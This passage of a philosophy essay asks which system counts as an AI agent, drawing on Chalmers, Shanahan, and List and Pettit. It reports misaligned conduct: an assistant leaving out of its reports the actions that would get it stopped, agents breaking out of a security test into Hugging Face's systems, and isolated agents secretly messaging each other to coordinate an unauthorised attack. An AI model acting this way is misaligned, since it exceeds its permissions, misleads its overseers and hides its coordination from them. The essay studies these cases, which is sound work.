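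The assistant's reports could also provide evidence. If it were honestly confused, it should make mistakes in both directions, including admitting to things it never did. If it leaves out only the actions that would make the programmer stop it, confusion is a poor explanation. Omissions that make unfinished work look finished would fit a trained goal better, since training may have rewarded appearing to succeed.

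OpenAI's disclosures favour the explanation that the model carried trained goals too far. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy but worse at staying within its scope. This would be expected if training had strengthened persistence in general, including against limits that users set. But two changes in one model are weak evidence of a common cause. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the company still planned to investigate what had gone wrong.

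The same article describes an earlier incident in which other OpenAI agents left a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to complete their assignment. If that description is accurate, the agents broke the assignment's limits in order to complete it, so the incident is not evidence that they had an independent aim.

These explanations also differ in what they imply about agency. A mistake implies nothing about agency, since a tool such as a drill can also slip. But Dung counts persisting with a task despite obstacles as part of goal-directedness, so if the AI carried a trained goal too far, that is some evidence of minimal agency, even though the goal came from people.

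If researchers found an aim that nobody intended, it would refute the claim that people deliberately supply all of a system's goals. But the aim would not necessarily be the system's own in any deeper sense, since it would presumably still come from training, as an accidental result of what the developers rewarded. Suppose two companies happen to produce models with identical weights, and only one of them meant its model to seek access to other systems. Fischer's reasoning about John and Mary implies that the companies' intentions make no difference to whether the aim belongs to the model. Whether a system obeys therefore doesn't settle whether it has goals of its own. An employee who never exceeds her instructions, for example, may be following them for her own reasons.

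## Which system would be the agent

In the login repair, "the coding assistant" could mean the trained model, one run of that model, the helpful character its answers present, or the model together with its harness. Someone who sees the repair as joint work might also include the programmer, and several instances that share a job might form a group that acts. Anyone applying Butlin's test for agency, or the enactivists', has to choose one of these first.

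Two changes help tell the candidates apart. Suppose the repair takes two days. On Monday night, someone replaces the assistant's notes with notes about a different shop, and the harness loads the new notes when a new session starts on Tuesday. That afternoon, during the session, the provider switches to a newer model, and the harness passes it the whole conversation.

| Candidate | What would hold the goals | What would do the acting | After the notes are swapped | After the model is replaced |
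|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Tendencies left by training, but not this particular repair | Nothing, until a machine runs them | Same agent | Different agent |
| One instance | The conversation so far, as the model processes it | The model as it runs on this conversation | Tuesday's session is a new instance anyway | Disputed |
| The character | The part the model is playing | The model that produces the character's words | Same character, with a false picture of its past | Same character, if the new model plays it the same way |
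| Model with harness | The request, instructions and notes, as the model processes them | The model selects steps and the harness carries them out | Same system with the wrong memories | Same system with a new core, or a new system |
| Programmer and assistant | The programmer's intentions, partly shaped by the assistant | Both | Same pair | Same programmer, perhaps with a new partner |
| A group of instances | Plans and decisions that the instances share | The members | Same group | Same group, if enough of its organisation survives |

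### One conversation, many machines

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2025) asks what users are talking to. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) reports that Chalmers had received hundreds of emails from people who regarded a language model as at least a colleague. They often wrote that a new being, with a name such as "Aura", had emerged from their conversations and had its own beliefs and projects.

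Chalmers avoids deciding whether such a being has a mind. He says that a system has a "quasi-belief" if people can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, and he defines "quasi-desire" in the same way. He admits that even simple systems can meet these definitions. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, has the quasi-belief that the flat is a certain shape. He is therefore looking for a "quasi-agent", and finding one would not show that it acts in Davidson's sense.

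*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) lists his five requirements. A candidate for the agent must actually process the inputs and produce the outputs, last through the conversation, and be a single unified system. Its apparent beliefs and desires must be coherent, and must be the ones that a theory attributes to it.

Chalmers rejects the model as the agent because it is an abstract function that could exist without any machine to run it, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across conversations that no single description fits. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one step of a conversation may run in New York, the next in Texas and the next in California, while a single chip handles many users at once.

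A "virtual instance" is the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computing happens, so it avoids the problem with hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, an online forum post, uses Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart. Computers around the world maintain the cart together, but it is real enough for a customer to put things in it and pay for them.

But a provider can change models during a conversation, for example by sending hard questions to a slower model. Chalmers does not want to say that the user is then talking to someone else, so he identifies the quasi-agent with a "thread", a series of instances that each receive the conversation's history from the one before.

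On this view, the thread continues through Tuesday's change of model but ends when a new session starts. Monday's quasi-agent would therefore be gone even if nobody had changed the notes. Compaction is harder to classify, because the next instance receives a summary instead of the history, but most users would think they were still talking to the same assistant.

### What connects one step with the next

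The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks users who sense a lasting companion are under an illusion. The forum post quotes his comparison with British doctors. Patients once saw the same doctor at every visit, and now they often see a different one who reads their notes. If the notes were fuller, the doctor would know more about the patient, but the patient would still be seeing a new doctor.

The comparison fits the notes file well, since Tuesday's session has only a partial record of Monday's, but it fits a single conversation less well. The post replies that a doctor brings her own brain and past to the notes, whereas a language model has only the weights and the text. A second doctor with exactly the same brain state and past experiences as the first would be a closer parallel, and it is less obvious that she would be someone else. This reply relies on the philosopher Derek Parfit's view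 that overlapping chains of memories, intentions and character traits matter more than having the same body.

Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch's claim that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step with the next by describing what happens inside the model. When a language model processes a token, it computes lists of numbers that record information about the token in its context. When it processes later tokens, components called attention heads draw on the relevant lists. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, predicting the next token from position 101 involves 8 heads in each of 80 layers, and each head can draw on 100 earlier positions. That makes 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections, each carrying 128 numbers.

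These figures show a lot of information flows between steps, but the same model could recalculate all of it from the transcript. A different model could not, because its weights would produce different numbers. The connections are therefore a reason to treat Tuesday's change of model as a break, and Beckmann and Butlin accept this. They prefer the virtual instance to the thread, so on their view a second interlocutor takes over the repair.

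Congdon raises a problem for both views. He expects that two models could take turns writing one token each and still produce an answer that makes sense, though he has not tried it. On the virtual instance view, two interlocutors would then be writing alternate tokens of the same sentence. On the thread view, there would be one interlocutor, but only because the text passes back and forth between the models, and Congdon doubts that this justifies talk of a lasting entity.

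The dispute matters most for agency when a new model takes over a plan that an old model wrote. Suppose the old model wrote that it would correct the password comparison and then test old accounts, and the new model does both. The shop's code would be the same on either view. On the thread view, one quasi-agent made the plan and carried it out, while on the virtual instance view, one made it and another adopted it, as a night nurse might follow the day nurse's plan.

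### The character

Shanahan and colleagues (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggest describing a chatbot as playing a part. People can then use words such as "knows" and "thinks" without meaning that the model knows or thinks as humans do. On this view, the assistant in the dialogue wants to repair the login page in the way that Hamlet wants revenge, and the model produces what such an assistant would plausibly write.

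Their other metaphor makes the character less definite. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, it may answer every question consistently and then name a pencil. But it had not settled on the pencil, so regenerating the last answer may produce a candle, which fits the earlier answers equally well. Shanahan and colleagues therefore picture the model as maintaining many possible characters at once, which the conversation gradually narrows.

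Role play explains why the same weights can sound like a patient teacher in one conversation and a pirate in another, but it does less to explain who acts. A model playing a programmer can change a shop's files through its harness, whereas an actor playing a thief doesn't steal anything. The forum post makes a similar point about Frodo, the hero of *The Lord of the Rings*, who cannot answer a reader or do anything to her. The character may be the best guide to which goals the behaviour fits, but the system that produces the character is what edits the files.

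An actor also has her own purposes, such as earning a living, but the metaphor doesn't give the model any. Beckmann and Butlin think more recent research makes it premature to conclude that there is no agent here, only a mechanism and a fiction. Researchers have found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. They have also found that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave like a villain on unrelated subjects. A character can therefore be a stable feature of how a model works, as well as a part it plays for one conversation.

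Beckmann and Butlin therefore take two further candidates seriously: a character as it occurs in a single instance, and a character as it occurs in a model more generally. The second has an odd consequence for the coding assistant. The same helpful programmer may appear in thousands of sessions at once, each with a different job and no access to the others. If all these programmers were one agent, it would be trying to repair the login page in one session and unaware in the others that the page exists.

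Congdon points out that a character can easily disappear. If a user tells the assistant to behave as a program that outputs only code, the friendly programmer character is gone in the next reply, but the thread continues because the history is still passed on. Someone who thinks the character is the agent has to say that one sentence ended it, while someone who thinks the thread is the agent has to say that it survived losing most of its apparent beliefs and desires. The programmer using the assistant would probably judge whether the agent survived by whether it still works on her login page.

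### The programmer and the assistant

van Lier adds the person. Her reply to Floridi's "agents without intelligence" is that the agent is a collaborative one, with a language model and a human as components. As long as a human supervises the work or takes part in it, the agent has at least the human's intelligence, so agency and intelligence have not come apart.

This is a good reply if the collaborative agent exists, but supervision alone does not create one. A foreman who supervises a crane does not form a third agent with it. The extended mind argument has the same gap, since a shared capacity need not belong to a shared agent. Supervision also varies. The programmer may check every edit, or she may go to lunch and return to find the repair finished. In the second case, it is harder to see her as part of whatever chose the steps, though she still set the goal.

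In later work, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil look for an artificial agent that has no human component. They propose combining the memory and planning of "generative agents" with tools like those of Coscientist, the system that ran chemical reactions. The candidate for agency is therefore the model together with its harness.

Barandiaran and Almendros keep the person as the agent but argue that the system can change how she forms her intentions. They call this "midtended" agency and distinguish it from assisted and extended agency. If a programmer has already decided to lock accounts after five failed attempts and an AI assistant writes the code, it assists her. If she relies on its notes to remember her decision, it may extend her agency, as a notebook extends Otto's. But suppose she types "lock the account after" and the assistant suggests "five failed attempts" before she has thought of a number.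 She accepts the suggestion and now intends the limit to be five, so the assistant has helped form her intention as well as carry it out.

A colleague could also have influenced her intention by suggesting the same number, but the AI's suggestions appear inside her unfinished sentences, perhaps hundreds of times a day, and look like her own words once she accepts them. She is still the agent in this account, because the intention becomes hers when she adopts it. But if she accepts suggestions without reading them, it is doubtful that she intended what they contain.

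Anscombe thought that a person who acts intentionally can usually answer the question "Why are you doing that?" In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney use her idea to argue that AI tools complicate people's ability to give reasons for what they do. If a customer asks why the limit is five, the programmer's only reason may be that the AI tool suggested it.

The same idea can also be used to object to joint agency. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs can ask each other why they are turning left, object to the answer and agree on something else. On some accounts, shared agency requires this kind of exchange. If so, a programmer and her assistant do not act together, because only she gives and asks for reasons in earnest. The assistant can ask her a question and explain an edit, but its explanation does not seem to commit it to anything, and it does not seem to have fair grounds for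 complaint if she ignores their agreement.

The objection is convincing against a partnership of equals, but less so against joint action in general. A father and his two-year-old can bake a cake together even though the child can't defend her choice of spoon. *Quasi-Sociality* discusses the possibility that future language models could be junior partners of this kind, in something between using a tool and working with a person. But the child is already an agent when she picks up the spoon, so her case shows that a junior partner can be bad at giving reasons, not that it can lack goals.

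### When a group acts

A group could be an agent even if none of the people or AI instances in it was acting on its own account. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit say that an agent needs states that represent how the world is, states that motivate it to change the world, and the capacity to act on both, all fitting together reasonably well. A crowd that runs from the rain does not qualify, because each person wants shelter for herself and the crowd has no goal of its own. A company may qualify if it has procedures for forming plans and correcting them.

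List and Pettit explain why a group's views cannot always match the majority's. Suppose three reviewers agree to release the new login page only if the repair is correct and the tests are thorough.

| | Is the repair correct? | Are the tests thorough? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

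Each reviewer is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The group could be consistent by voting only on the conditions, but it would then release the page against the view of two of its three members. List and Pettit take this as a reason to treat some groups as agents in their own right, even though a group's attitudes still depend on its members.

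In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List applies the same conditions to AI systems. He argues that companies and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals and affect society. He also tentatively holds that either could be morally responsible if, among other conditions, it can make moral judgments and control what it does. The conditions don't include being made of people, so several instances of a model could in principle form a group agent.

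Something like this may have happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on separate tasks in a security test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated, found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 then joined the attack, which nobody had authorised.

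List and Pettit's condition on representation seems to hold at least in part. The agents pooled their findings, and a mistaken belief about how they would be judged on the test shaped what they did together. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they shared the aim of finding a general way to pass them anyway. As for the capacity to act, METR thinks that together they reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

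A simpler explanation for some of this is that instances of one model tend to react alike, as people all open umbrellas when it rains. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed to contain too little information, perhaps because the same or a similar model had written them. Similarity could also help explain why more than 90 per cent of 533 agents that had been active for some hours beforehand joined in.

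But similarity doesn't explain the division of labour. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. The agents also developed rules about who was in charge of a shared item and when others should wait. In one case, an agent stopped responding while it was in charge of something its team needed. A teammate looked at how the team had handled an earlier absence, said it would take over, waited for objections and then took over. When the first agent returned, it thanked the teammate and left the new arrangement in place.

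In other episodes, the agents look much less like a group with procedures. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a serious proposal and took their silence as consent. Another asked everyone to wait, then found that someone had overwritten its work.

The best evidence that the group itself had a goal is that some agents risked their own tasks to get information for what they called "the collective". But recruiters looked for agents that had little left to lose, and an agent that proposed one such experiment later decided that the risk to its own task was too great. METR also found that agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". Individual motives may be enough to explain these sacrifices, just as a person who gives blood helps strangers without forming a group agent with them.

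Small teams with shared plans and rules come closer to List and Pettit's conditions than the 700 do. The larger effort depended heavily on a few coordinators, and activity fell after they and many other agents stopped at the same time, apparently because of something outside their control. This drop is weak evidence for or against the larger group being an agent, since a company would also struggle if most of its managers and staff suddenly left.

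### Counting the agents

The number of agents involved in July depends on which candidate is the agent. If the weights are the agent, there were at least two, because two models took part. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity and that an unreleased model was the main one involved. There were about 700 agents if each instance with its harness counts as one, but only one if the whole effort was a group agent. A person together with a system is the least plausible candidate here, since OpenAI's staff started the runs but had no part in the plan.

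Early in the episode, an agent called PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to another agent that had the same task and more resources. The second agent called the first its "predecessor" but chose a slightly different name to tell the two apart. It received only a file of findings, not the whole history, so it did not continue the same thread in Chalmers's sense. If we count agents by their weights, though, one agent may have been writing to itself.

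Praise and blame also depend on which system counts as the agent. At least one agent declined to take part in the attack, apparently because it judged it malicious. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a reader on the forum LessWrong asked for the agent's name so that people could honour it. This request makes sense if the agent is a single instance of a model, but if the agent is the model itself, the one that refused may also be one of those that attacked.

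None of this requires a change in the theory of agency. It also differs from frame-dependence, because two people can agree about every boundary and still be asking about different systems. Dung's account, for example, requires an agent to have at least a minimal goal. Someone who accepts this account can deny that weights stored on a disk are an agent, because they have no behaviour from which anyone could infer a goal. The same person can accept that those weights are an agent when they run in a harness, because they then meet the requirement. They can also doubt that the programmer and the assistant together are an agent. The pair affects the world more than either does alone, but the programmer's goals already explain why they work on the login page, so the pair probably has no goal of its own.
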